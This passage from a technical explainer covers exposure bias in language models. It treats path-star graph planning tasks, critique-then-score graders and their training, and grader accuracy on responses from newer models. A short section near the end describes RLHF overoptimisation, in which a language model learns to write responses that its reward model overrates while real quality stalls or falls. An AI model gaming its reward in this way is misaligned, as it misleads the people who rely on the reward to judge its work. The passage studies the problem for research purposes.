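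To remove the shortcut, they replaced every answer token in the prefix with the same dummy token, during training and use, and left the targets unchanged. This "teacherless" model has to use only the graph and the goal to predict the whole path. In another experiment, they kept teacher forcing but reversed the answer, so that each step had only one possible continuation. The table shows the share of correct paths on graphs with five arms of four nodes each, like the example. GPT-2 Large was pretrained on text, while a small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent network, were trained from scratch.

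| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold prefix | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Dummy tokens as prefix | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Gold prefix, path reversed | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The teacherless GPT-2 learned the last nodes of the path first, which suggests that it did work backwards. Removing the shortcut is not enough by itself, as the zeros show. Without the shortcut, the two smaller models could not even fit their training data.

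*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) replicated the failure with small transformers. In the original setting, none of 11 training runs succeeded with any number of arms from two to five. The runs also failed when the first node was the only target, and Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same for GPT-2 Large, which reached 18.9% with five arms. The shortcut therefore seems to remove the supervision that would have made the first node learnable, rather than interfere with learning that node directly.

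### Easier versions of the same problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that scheduled sampling and related methods do not address this failure, because they assume that the model has already learned to predict the next token accurately. But Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable by masking some tokens of the gold prefix or replacing them with random nodes, as a simple stand-in for scheduled sampling. If 22 replaces 75 in the prefix, the target is still 18, but the connection from 22 leads to 6. The model can no longer look up the target from the previous node, so it has to work back from the goal to 18, which is part of the way back to 75. In ordinary text, replacing a token may make the original target wrong, but here the target stays correct because the graph and the goal fully determine the answer.

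Another of Frydenlund's methods kept the prefix unchanged but made the target a random node on the correct arm during training, instead of always the last node. When the target is 18, the first node is only one lookup away, so the model can learn short searches before long ones. The models learned the task on small graphs even though the shortcut remained available throughout training. Training on arms of different lengths also worked. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself, and that fears about next-token prediction in general are "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

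The success on small graphs refutes the claim that teacher forcing can never learn this task. It is weaker evidence about harder problems, because all of these methods became unreliable as the number or length of the arms grew.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the correct prefix but trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. In the sequence 10, 75, 18, for example, a second output layer has to predict 18 after seeing only 10. When generating text, the model still writes one token at a time with its first output layer. DeepSeek-V3 is one of the large models trained with a version of this method.

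Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested the method on graphs with two arms. Accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, but predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 training examples. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the extra prediction gives the first layer a separate training signal. The first layer learns to locate the goal, and the second layer follows a connection backwards from it.

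They also built a binary tree that branches at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data, which fits the idea that the shortcut had been limiting it. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so part of its advantage must have another source.

The method is less reliable on graphs with more arms. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on five-arm graphs even with four output layers, but a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results from training a model to predict its own next internal state. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion language models, which fill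 in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, also solved the five-arm task, though some of their training runs made no progress. Autoregressive models stayed at about 20% accuracy.

Results on other planning problems vary widely. Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. On Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, they raised it only from 60% to 65%. For Blocksworld, a problem about rearranging blocks, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports 77.9% for ordinary training and 85.7% for the best variant at the largest training size.

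### Larger models and longer arms

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested whether large pretrained models still have the problem. They asked the models for only the first node and did not let them write out any reasoning. A model passed at a given arm length if it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin for at least one number of arms.

A small transformer trained from scratch solved graphs with arms of up to three nodes, one fewer than in the example above. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved graphs with arms of up to five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached seven with a few worked examples in its prompt. Large models can therefore learn Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest graphs, but they fail again when the arms are slightly longer.

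The models seem to have trouble discovering the method. Those trained only on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than chance, yet those trained on arms of five could handle up to eight. This supports Frydenlund's point about easier versions. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward search solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

These tests show how hard the first decision remains when the model is trained on that decision alone. Because a one-node answer has no correct prefix to exploit, the tests leave open whether large models still learn the shortcut.

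### Which failures the shortcut can explain

Reliance on the prefix can explain why a model fails when it must use the input to decide something it could usually infer from the prefix in training. This description fits a translation model that opens an unfamiliar sentence with "Do not" and continues in fluent medical English, and a path-finding model that takes the wrong arm of a graph and then follows it without error. The translation model fails mainly on text from a new field, while the path-finding model fails even on ordinary test graphs, so unfamiliar inputs can expose the shortcut, but it can also cause failures on familiar ones. Different training can make both kinds of model use the input more, as Korakakis and Vlachos also found when they trained translation models with scheduled sampling.

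The shortcut cannot explain errors caused by gaps in the training data. If "Ableugner" never appears in the training text, a system may make full use of the German input and still be unable to translate the word. "Dleugner" looks like such a case, because the system evidently used the input. Facts, names and technical terms can also be absent from the data, and mixing the model's own tokens into its training prefixes does not add them.

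An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving the model an unfamiliar source sentence and a correct prefix of its translation, then replacing the source with an unrelated sentence. If the next-token probabilities hardly change, the model is relying on the prefix. If they change a lot but were wrong with the original source, the model probably lacks knowledge. Wang and Sennrich's distractors changed the translation and kept the source, so they can't be used to tell which cause produced the remaining hallucinations.

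Reliance on correct prefixes can't explain why a grader that returns only a score misjudges responses from a newer model, because the grader's output has no prefix.

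## Graders that write a critique before they score

Some graders write a critique of a response before they score it, so the critique is a prefix to the score. Developers often fine-tune these graders on critiques written by people or by a stronger model. The grader therefore learns to score after one of those critiques but in use scores after its own, which is the mismatch that causes exposure bias.

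### What a grader reads before it scores

| Grader | What it reads before the score | Its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and response | None |
| Critique, then score or verdict | Prompt, response or responses, critique | The critique |
| Several scores in turn | Prompt, response, earlier scores | The earlier scores |

A scalar reward model is a language model with a reward head, a small output layer that produces a single number instead of predicting the next token. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a stronger model has chosen the better one. If the model scores the better response r⁺ and the other r⁻, the usual loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is:

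loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the better response scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the model gives the better one a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

A scalar reward model scores a response that another system wrote, so it has no exposure bias in the strict sense. An unusual response can still make its score inaccurate (a response shift).

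When a grader writes a critique before it scores, the mismatch can arise within the critique, where each token follows the grader's own earlier tokens, and at the score, which follows the whole critique. It is easier to study at the score because the correct score doesn't depend on the critique. If a person preferred response A, A should score higher whatever the grader has written about it. The grader's training data therefore contain the right answer for every critique it might write, whereas a translation model has no reference for what should follow "We lost".

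### A reward head that reads its own critiques

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) compared a reward head trained on a stronger model's critiques with one trained on the grader's own critiques. They built their graders, called CLoud, from Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are now old.

For each training prompt, they sampled two responses from a small chat model. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, chose the better response and wrote a critique of each one. They call these the oracle critiques. The instructions for writing them asked how helpful, relevant and concise the response was, and ruled out a numerical score. Training then had three stages:

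1. The model learned to write critiques by supervised fine-tuning on the oracle critiques.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote its own critique of every response in the training data, and these replaced the oracle critiques.
3. The researchers added a reward head and trained the whole model on the new data.

With c⁺ and c⁻ for the critiques of the better and the worse response, the loss in the third stage was:

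loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ × (critique loss)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the reward head also reads the critique. The critique loss is the cross-entropy over the tokens of both critiques, and it keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight λ was 1.25 for the smaller grader and 0.75 for the larger one.

To test whether the second stage mattered, Ankner and colleagues trained other graders with the same loss but kept the oracle critiques. After training, every grader had to write its own critiques.

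The graders were tested in two ways. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of responses, and a grader is right if it gives the better response the higher score. In the best-of-16 test, the grader picks the best of 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and a judge compares its choice with a response from a stronger model. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each grader's result and that of a scalar reward model, which writes no critique. The second row is calculated from the published gaps between the two kinds of training.

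| Critiques used to train the score | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16 win rate, 8B | Best-of-16 win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Oracle | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

Training on oracle critiques lowered the smaller grader's RewardBench score by 5.60 points and the larger one's by 3.03. Their best-of-16 win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, respectively. In three of these four results, the graders trained on oracle critiques did worse than if they had written no critique.

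The RewardBench result is the stronger evidence. The 405-billion-parameter model that judged the best-of-16 test had also chosen the better responses and written the oracle critiques, so the test partly measures agreement with that model. The differences in that test are also small. A gap of 1.56 points is about 8 of the 500 prompts, although Ankner and colleagues averaged over four sets of responses.

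### Why a good critique can be a bad teacher

The reward head may do worse on the grader's own critiques because their wording is unfamiliar. It may also have learned to rely too heavily on critiques. The oracle's critiques came from the same model that chose the better response, so they should predict that choice well. The reward head could therefore fit its training data while making little use of the response itself. Wang and Sennrich suspected a similar shortcut in their medical translation systems.

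Suppose the oracle's critiques point to the better response in 95% of pairs and the grader's own critiques do so in 70%. Suppose also that the grader can pick the better response 75% of the time by reading both without a critique, and that all these errors are independent. A grader trained to score from oracle critiques learns to follow the critique whenever it conflicts with its own reading of the responses. In use, it has only its own critiques, so it is right 70% of the time. If it is trained on its own critiques instead, it learns to follow its reading and is right 75% of the time. In this example, training on oracle critiques makes the grader worse than one that writes no critiques, as happened with the 8-billion-parameter grader.

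A grader's score should not depend entirely on its critique, because the critique can be wrong. One published example asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, but one response gave −1. CLoud's 8-billion-parameter grader wrote that −1 was "the only valid solution", which is false, but still gave this response a lower score (−0.0149) than the correct one (0.0027). The lower score may have been based on the response itself, or on the critique's criticism that the response had not checked its solution.

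Ankner and colleagues also had the grader write up to 16 critiques of each response and averaged the scores. This raised accuracy on reasoning questions by at most 0.70 points for the smaller grader and 0.49 for the larger one, and did not help on other questions. Averaging should have helped more if the errors in the critiques were mostly random, so the grader probably tends to repeat the same mistake across critiques of the same response.

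### What else differed between the two kinds of training

Comparing self-generated critiques with oracle critiques changes both what the reward head reads and the targets for the critique loss in the third stage. A grader trained on its own critiques learns little from that loss, so its critiques stay much the same, while a grader trained on oracle critiques keeps learning to imitate the larger model. By the end of training, the two graders differ in the critiques they write as well as in how they score.

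It is hard to predict which side this favours. The mismatch does more harm than the table suggests if further imitation improved the critiques, and less if it led to overfitting. Ankner and colleagues also don't say whether the graders trained on oracle critiques began the third stage from the fine-tuned model, or whether they tuned the learning rate and λ separately for these graders. The best settings may differ between the two kinds of data.

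A cleaner experiment would freeze the critique-writing model after the first stage, then train two copies of a separate scoring model on the same responses, one with oracle critiques and the other with the frozen model's critiques. At test time, both copies would receive the same critiques, so any difference in accuracy would come from the critiques they were trained on.

The effect is probably too large for these details to explain all of it. The loss was also larger for the smaller grader, whose critiques were probably less like those of the 405-billion-parameter model. That fits the mismatch explanation, although a larger grader may also be better at judging a response when the critique is poor.

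### Human critiques during the test

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, made the opposite choice and trained their reward head on gold critiques. Their 7-billion-parameter grader scores answers to questions about images and videos. Human annotators ranked the answers and briefly explained their rankings, and GPT-4o expanded the explanations into fuller critiques. The grader learned to write these critiques and to score answers at the same time. Zhang and colleagues call the use of gold critiques teacher forcing and say it protects the reward head from the noisy critiques a model writes early in training.

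The grader was tested on 170 pairs of answers. The first column of results gives the share of pairs it ranked correctly, and the second gives the share of questions for which it ranked every pair correctly.

| Training | Critique at test | Pairs | Whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | None | 75% | 50% |
| Scores and short human notes | The grader's own | 79% | 57% |
| Scores and expanded notes | The grader's own | 85% | 67% |
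| Scores and expanded notes | Human | 93% | 87% |

Learning to write critiques helped even though the reward head had been trained only on gold critiques. A mismatch between those critiques and the ones the grader writes therefore does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a critique. The same was true of CLoud's larger grader on RewardBench.

The last two rows differ only in the critique given to the reward head. Human critiques raised accuracy by 8 points, or about 14 pairs. Exposure bias may explain some of the gain, because the reward head was trained on human critiques. But human critiques are also more accurate. The annotators who wrote them had also made the rankings, so their explanations can reveal the answer that the grader is supposed to find. Even a reward head with no exposure bias should do better with them.

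In the earlier example, a grader whose score was trained on oracle critiques would be right 95% of the time with oracle critiques at test and 70% of the time with its own. This 25-point gap overstates the harm from training on oracle critiques, because training the score on the grader's own critiques would recover only 5 points. The other 20 come from the lower quality of the grader's critiques.

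Separating the two causes takes a second reward head, trained on the grader's own critiques, and a test of both heads with both kinds of critique:

| Score trained on | Tested with gold critiques | Tested with the grader's own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Gold critiques | 95% in the example | 70% in the example |
| The grader's own critiques | 75% in the example | 75% in the example |

Both heads in the last column read the same critiques, so the difference between the two rows measures the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues report only the first row, while Ankner and colleagues report only the last column. Their results can't be combined because they come from different models and tests.

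Better critiques don't always help with every type of question. Most of the improvement in ranking pairs came from questions with short answers, where accuracy rose from 71% to 100%. On safety questions, it rose only from 66% to 69%. The reward head evidently could not turn a human explanation of a safety problem into the right ranking, even though it was trained on explanations of that kind. Neither exposure bias nor a poor critique explains that failure. Each type had only about ten questions, so these figures are rough.

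Zhang and colleagues' grader got worse when they sampled several critiques and averaged the scores. They attribute this to occasional inaccurate critiques. The reward head may also rely too heavily on critiques, because a head trained only on accurate ones has no examples of when to disregard one. Repeating the test with a head trained on the grader's own critiques would show whether this over-reliance is the reason.

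### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Many newer graders have no separate reward head and write their verdict as text after the critique. Supervised fine-tuning trains them to predict both the critique and the verdict from gold prefixes. With reinforcement learning, the grader writes its own critique and verdict, and the optimiser makes outputs with a correct verdict more probable. This trains the grader on its own text, as on-policy distillation does, but it also changes the training signal, so a gain over supervised fine-tuning may have little to do with exposure bias.

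Two papers report good results from this kind of training. In *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), graders learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck whether a response was correct. *JudgeLRM* (2025) compared a grader trained only by reinforcement learning with a fine-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement-trained grader's advantage in F1 grew by about 2 points for every 10-point increase in the share of a field's tasks that required reasoning. One possible reason is that such tasks need longer critiques, which give the grader's own errors more chances to mislead it. Another is that the grader can learn more from a reward on these tasks.

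*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods that help to separate these explanations. Its critic reads a solution to a maths problem, judges whether it is correct and gives advice, and another model then revises the solution. Each method either consists of supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of critiques or starts from it. The table shows how often the critic judged the original solution correctly, averaged over three tests of the kind it had trained on.

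| Method | Additional training on the critic's own critiques | 3B critic | 7B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| STaR | Fine-tuning on critiques that led to a correct revision | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| Retroformer | Reward based on the revision | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| CTRL | Reward based on the revision | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Critique-RL | Reward for a correct judgement, then also for a correct revision | 80.1% | 84.6% |

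The last four methods all train the critic on its own text, but only Critique-RL, which directly rewards a correct judgement, gains more than 4 points over supervised fine-tuning. Training a critic on its own text therefore explains little of Critique-RL's 12-point advantage. In preliminary experiments, the critiques for fine-tuning came from a chat version of the same model. They were probably close to what the critic would write anyway, so there may have been little mismatch between training and use to remove.

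Xi and colleagues also tested the critics on two sets of maths problems outside the training data. With the 7-billion-parameter critic, 89.7% of revised answers on SVAMP were correct after Critique-RL, compared with 83.0% after supervised fine-tuning. On TheoremQA, a harder set, the figures were 21.4% and 20.5%. With the smaller critic, the gains were 3.6 points on SVAMP and 1.5 on TheoremQA. These figures measure the accuracy of the revised answers, so the gains could have come from more useful advice without any improvement in grading.

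### Graders on unfamiliar comparisons

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, measured grading accuracy directly on seven sets of comparisons. They trained graders on 60,000 pairs of responses, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. Supervised fine-tuning used only those 12,000. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, used all 60,000 and rewarded correct verdicts in the required format. It samples several assessments of the same pair and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

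This comparison would be unequal, but Li and colleagues also tested RC-GRPO, which used only the 12,000 pairs with critiques and rewarded both correct verdicts and agreement with the human reasons. The table shows accuracy on HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques, and average accuracy on five sets from sources outside the training data. The average excludes the remaining set, LitBench, because its source is in the larger training collection.

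| Training | HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | Unfamiliar, Qwen3-4B | HelpSteer3, Gemma3-12B | Unfamiliar, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 61.1% | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 12,000 pairs | 72.2% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 63.7% |
| RC-GRPO, 12,000 pairs | 74.5% | 64.6% | 74.9% | 65.1% |
| GRPO, 60,000 pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% | 75.8% | 65.9% |

When trained on the same 12,000 pairs, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar comparisons by 5.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.4 for Gemma3-12B. On HelpSteer3, it led by only 2.3 and 0.6 points. The extra 48,000 pairs helped little on the unfamiliar sets, so the amount of data does not explain the advantage. In translation, minimum risk training similarly helped mainly on text from unfamiliar fields.

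Exposure bias is one possible explanation. Another is that fine-tuning on human critiques replaced a better way of judging that the model already had. Qwen3-4B dropped below its untrained accuracy on the unfamiliar sets, with the largest fall on RewardBench 2, from 52.3% to 46.2%. Gemma3-12B improved on the same test, from 44.1% to 52.9%, so fine-tuning on gold critiques doesn't always hurt a grader on unfamiliar material. One could estimate how much of the fall comes from the grader's own prefixes by comparing the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the unfamiliar sets when it is given gold critiques and when it uses its own. The same comparison could be run on a version whose verdicts were trained on its own critiques.

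Reinforcement learning creates a different risk. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, so the reward also strengthens bad critiques that happen to precede a correct verdict. Li and colleagues' own method, EnGRICH, adds a reward for critiques that cover the important points correctly. It reached 68.4% and 69.0% on the unfamiliar sets. When they removed that reward from the Gemma3-12B grader, the share of correct verdicts with an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26% on HelpSteer3, as judged by GPT-5.5. A grader trained only on verdicts can therefore become more accurate while its critiques still don't reliably show its reasons.

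### Earlier scores as a prefix

A grader that gives several ratings in one output generates each rating with the earlier ones in its context. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) tested whether earlier ratings affect later ones, using SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for coherence and three other qualities. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for all four ratings in one output and changed the position of coherence in the list. They found that the coherence rating depended on the ratings before it, an effect they call anchoring, and that this made the ratings less accurate.

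The graders in this experiment were prompted chat models with no fine-tuning on ratings, so the result can't show that training on gold ratings causes anchoring. The first rating can also reasonably have some influence on later ones, because a summary that is good in one respect is often good in others. But the grader's own first rating adds no new information about the summary. Treating it as evidence resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model learns from its own action as if an expert had taken it.

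Fine-tuning on human ratings could strengthen the effect. During training, the gold prefix for the second rating contains a person's first rating, which reveals something about how that person judged the summary. A grader can use that first rating to predict the second without reading the summary closely. When the grader is used after training, it has only its own first rating, which may be wrong.

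Suppose each later rating is halfway between the rating the summary deserves and the previous rating. If the first rating is 2 points too high, the second is 1 point too high, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. The error fades because the grader still gives half the weight to the summary. If the previous rating had 90% of the weight, the later errors would be 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 points, and one mistake would make the whole assessment unreliable.

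Developers can remove this prefix by asking for each rating in a separate request, but the grader then has to process the response several times. If they want all the ratings in one output, they can measure the influence of the first rating by replacing it with a wrong one and checking how much the others change.

### Training the score on what the grader writes

CLoud's results favour training a grader to score from its own critiques. This works much like DAgger, with the human preference as the expert. The same preference label applies whatever critiques the grader writes, so the training is easy to do and nobody has to label the new critiques.

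The critiques used to train the score should be for responses that the grader has not already been trained on. CLoud generated its own critiques for the same responses it had been trained on with the oracle's critiques, so it may have partly memorized the oracle's wording. Its critiques of new responses would then be worse than those used to train its reward head. Developers can avoid this by using one part of the data to teach critique writing and another to train the score. If later training noticeably changes the critiques, developers should generate new ones.

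EnGRICH takes a similar precaution in training an auxiliary model that checks critiques against a list of important points. When the checker is used, another model generates the list, so Li and colleagues trained it on generated lists and on critiques sampled from the grader. They did not test how much this helped.

Testing the trained grader with both gold critiques and its own shows what to improve. If it is much more accurate with gold critiques, even after being trained to score from its own, improving its critiques is the more promising goal. If accuracy is the same with both, the scoring may be robust to flawed critiques, or it may ignore critiques altogether. Swapping the critiques of two responses distinguishes these cases, because the scores should change if they depend on the critiques.

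None of these teams tried scheduled sampling on a grader. Using it within a critique would cause its usual problem of misaligned targets. To train the score, a developer could start with gold critiques and gradually replace them with the grader's own. This would address Zhang and colleagues' concern about noise early in training, but CLoud addresses it more simply by teaching the model to write critiques first.

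Scheduled sampling may be better suited to producing a sequence of ratings. Each rating has a fixed place in the output, so a wrong first rating doesn't misalign the target for the second. Huszár's objection is also much weaker here, because a developer would want each rating to depend more on the response and less on the earlier ratings.

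## Graders that meet responses from newer models

A grader that has learned to score from its own critiques can still misjudge a response unlike any it was trained on. Developers often train a grader on responses from the models available at the time, then use it to judge responses from models released later. This difference between the two sets of responses isn't exposure bias, because the grader didn't write them.

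### Why the grader's own tokens don't supply the missing examples

Suppose a grader learned from maths solutions in which most mistakes were arithmetic slips and none was an overlooked case. A newer model makes few slips, but it sometimes overlooks a case at the start and then reasons correctly from there to a wrong answer. Scheduled sampling would replace parts of the gold critiques with the grader's own words, which would give it practice in reaching a verdict after a flawed critique. But those critiques would still be about the old solutions, none of which overlooks a case. Training the score on complete self-written critiques, as CLoud does, has the same limitation. A medical translation system has a similar problem when it meets a word it has never seen.

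Such training could help indirectly. A grader that can't rely on its critique has to read the response more closely, and this may carry over to unfamiliar responses.

Responses from stronger models can also be harder for any grader to judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on solutions from 15 generator models. The verifiers accepted most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, but caught fewer of the wrong ones as the generators became stronger. The paper's explanation is that a strong model carries an early mistake through a consistent, well-structured solution, while weak models often contradict themselves. Training on the newer responses may not remove this difficulty.

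### Weak and strong responses to the same questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured response shift by training graders on one group of models and testing them on another. They used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. They built the data as follows:

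1. Nine chat models answered each question 20 times. Four older or smaller models got 17% to 26% of their DeepScaleR answers right, and five newer or larger ones got 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the ranges were 34% to 43% and 56% to 69%. The two groups never overlapped, so the researchers called them weak and strong.
2. They paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so a grader could not succeed by recognising which model wrote the better one.
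3. They kept only questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong set, so that harder questions could not explain a difference between the two.
4. GPT-4o wrote several critiques with verdicts for each pair. The known answers showed which verdicts were right.

The graders started from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and none was trained on its own responses. Each was trained with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only critiques with a correct verdict, direct preference optimisation (DPO) made critiques with a correct verdict more probable relative to those with a wrong one, and the third method combined the two losses. Each training set had 70,000 examples for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

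A grader got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct response in both orders of presentation. Independent random guesses would therefore score 25%. With "old" for a grader trained on weak responses and "new" for one trained on strong responses, the four measures are:

- Future-proofing: the old grader's accuracy on strong responses minus its accuracy on weak ones.
- Refresh advantage: the new grader's accuracy on strong responses minus the old grader's.
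- Backward compatibility: the new grader's accuracy on weak responses minus the old grader's.
- Compatibility shift: the new grader's accuracy on weak responses minus its accuracy on strong ones.

### What the shift cost

The table gives these measures for DeepScaleR in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Singh and colleagues published for questions absent from training.

| Grader and training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
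|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
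| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Average | −3.6 | +4.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

Every old grader was less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones, and retraining on strong responses made every grader more accurate on them. With 2,500 test pairs in each set, chance alone can shift a single accuracy by a point or two, so the consistency of these results across graders is more convincing than any one figure.

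The paper's text attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B trained with DPO alone, but according to the published accuracies, Ministral-8B trained with both losses had that gain. With DPO alone, the two models gained almost the same amount, so the comparison doesn't support the paper's claim that larger graders benefit more from new data.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the published results cover only the two Mistral models. Future-proofing averaged −0.9 points and the refresh advantage averaged +2.7. Graders trained on strong responses were on average 0.7 points better at judging weak ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the shift matters less for questions that depend on knowledge than for those that require long reasoning.

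### Harder responses or unfamiliar ones

Singh and colleagues conclude that moving from weak to strong responses is harder for graders than the reverse. On DeepScaleR, the average loss was 3.6 points from weak to strong and 1.6 points from strong to weak, although three of the nine combinations showed the opposite pattern (Ministral-8B with DPO, and Mistral-24B with SFT or DPO). On MMLU-Pro, the two losses were nearly equal.

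Part of the difference may have nothing to do with training. The average accuracies on DeepScaleR were:

| Trained on | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak responses | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Strong responses | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Suppose strong responses are d points harder for every grader, and a grader loses another m points on unfamiliar responses, whether they are strong or weak. The old grader then loses m + d points on strong responses, and the new grader loses m − d on weak ones. Setting these equal to 3.6 and 1.6 gives m = 2.6 and d = 1.0. Under these assumptions, unfamiliarity accounts for 2.6 of the old grader's 3.6-point loss, and the difference between the two graders' losses comes entirely from the difficulty of the strong responses.

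The models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on strong responses before fine-tuning, so the choice of fine-tuning data can't have caused that gap. Because their accuracy was only 28% to 41% at that stage, the gap is a rough guide to how much harder strong responses are to grade.

Retraining mostly restored accuracy. With DPO, alone or combined with SFT, the new graders judged strong responses at least as well as the old graders had judged weak ones in five of six cases. In the sixth, the new grader was 0.3 points short. With SFT alone, the two smaller graders were still 2 to 4 points short.

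### Continuing from the old grader

A developer can train the old grader further on new responses instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO. They gave the old graders one pass through the strong training set, while graders trained from scratch got three. The table shows accuracy on strong responses to questions that were not in the training data.

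| Grader | Old grader | After continued training | Trained from scratch on strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continued training left the two Mistral models about 4 points less accurate than retraining from scratch did, although Singh and colleagues write that the advantage of retraining largely disappeared for these models. A smaller gap between old and new responses is not always an improvement. The future-proofing measure approached zero for both models mainly because their accuracy on weak responses fell, by 1.1 points for Ministral-8B and 1.7 for Mistral-24B.

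With a setting that let the graders move further from their starting point, Llama-3.1-8B reached 38.4% on strong responses, but both Mistral models fell below their old accuracy. More passes might have closed the gap, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuing training is worse than starting again when both use the same amount of new data.

### New questions

Singh and colleagues also tested whether graders do worse on unfamiliar questions. They compared each grader's accuracy on new responses to questions from its training set with its accuracy on responses from the same models to questions it had never seen. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was 4.9 points, which is more than the average drop from the shift to strong responses. Mistral-24B trained with both losses fell from 81.3% to 71.1%, while Ministral-8B trained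 with SFT on strong responses was the only grader to improve, by 0.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, every grader's accuracy dropped by between 1 and 5 points.

Before fine-tuning, the models scored about the same on both sets of questions, so the unseen ones were probably no harder. More likely, the graders remembered answers or methods from training and could check new responses against them. The graders learned least from SFT, which also produced the smallest average loss on new questions.

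### A model that moves away from its grader

The shift can also occur within one training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually trained on preferences between responses from the language model's starting version. As training changes the language model, its responses become less like those in the preference data, and it may learn to write responses that the reward model overrates. The reward then keeps rising while the quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

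*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited preference data on the starting version's responses would not solve this in general. A reward model that cannot match human preferences everywhere matches them most closely on the kinds of responses in its training data, and the best fit for the starting version's responses is usually not the best fit for the current version's. Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis of exposure bias similarly depends on the model being unable to represent its data.

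Their remedy needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current model would still be likely to write:

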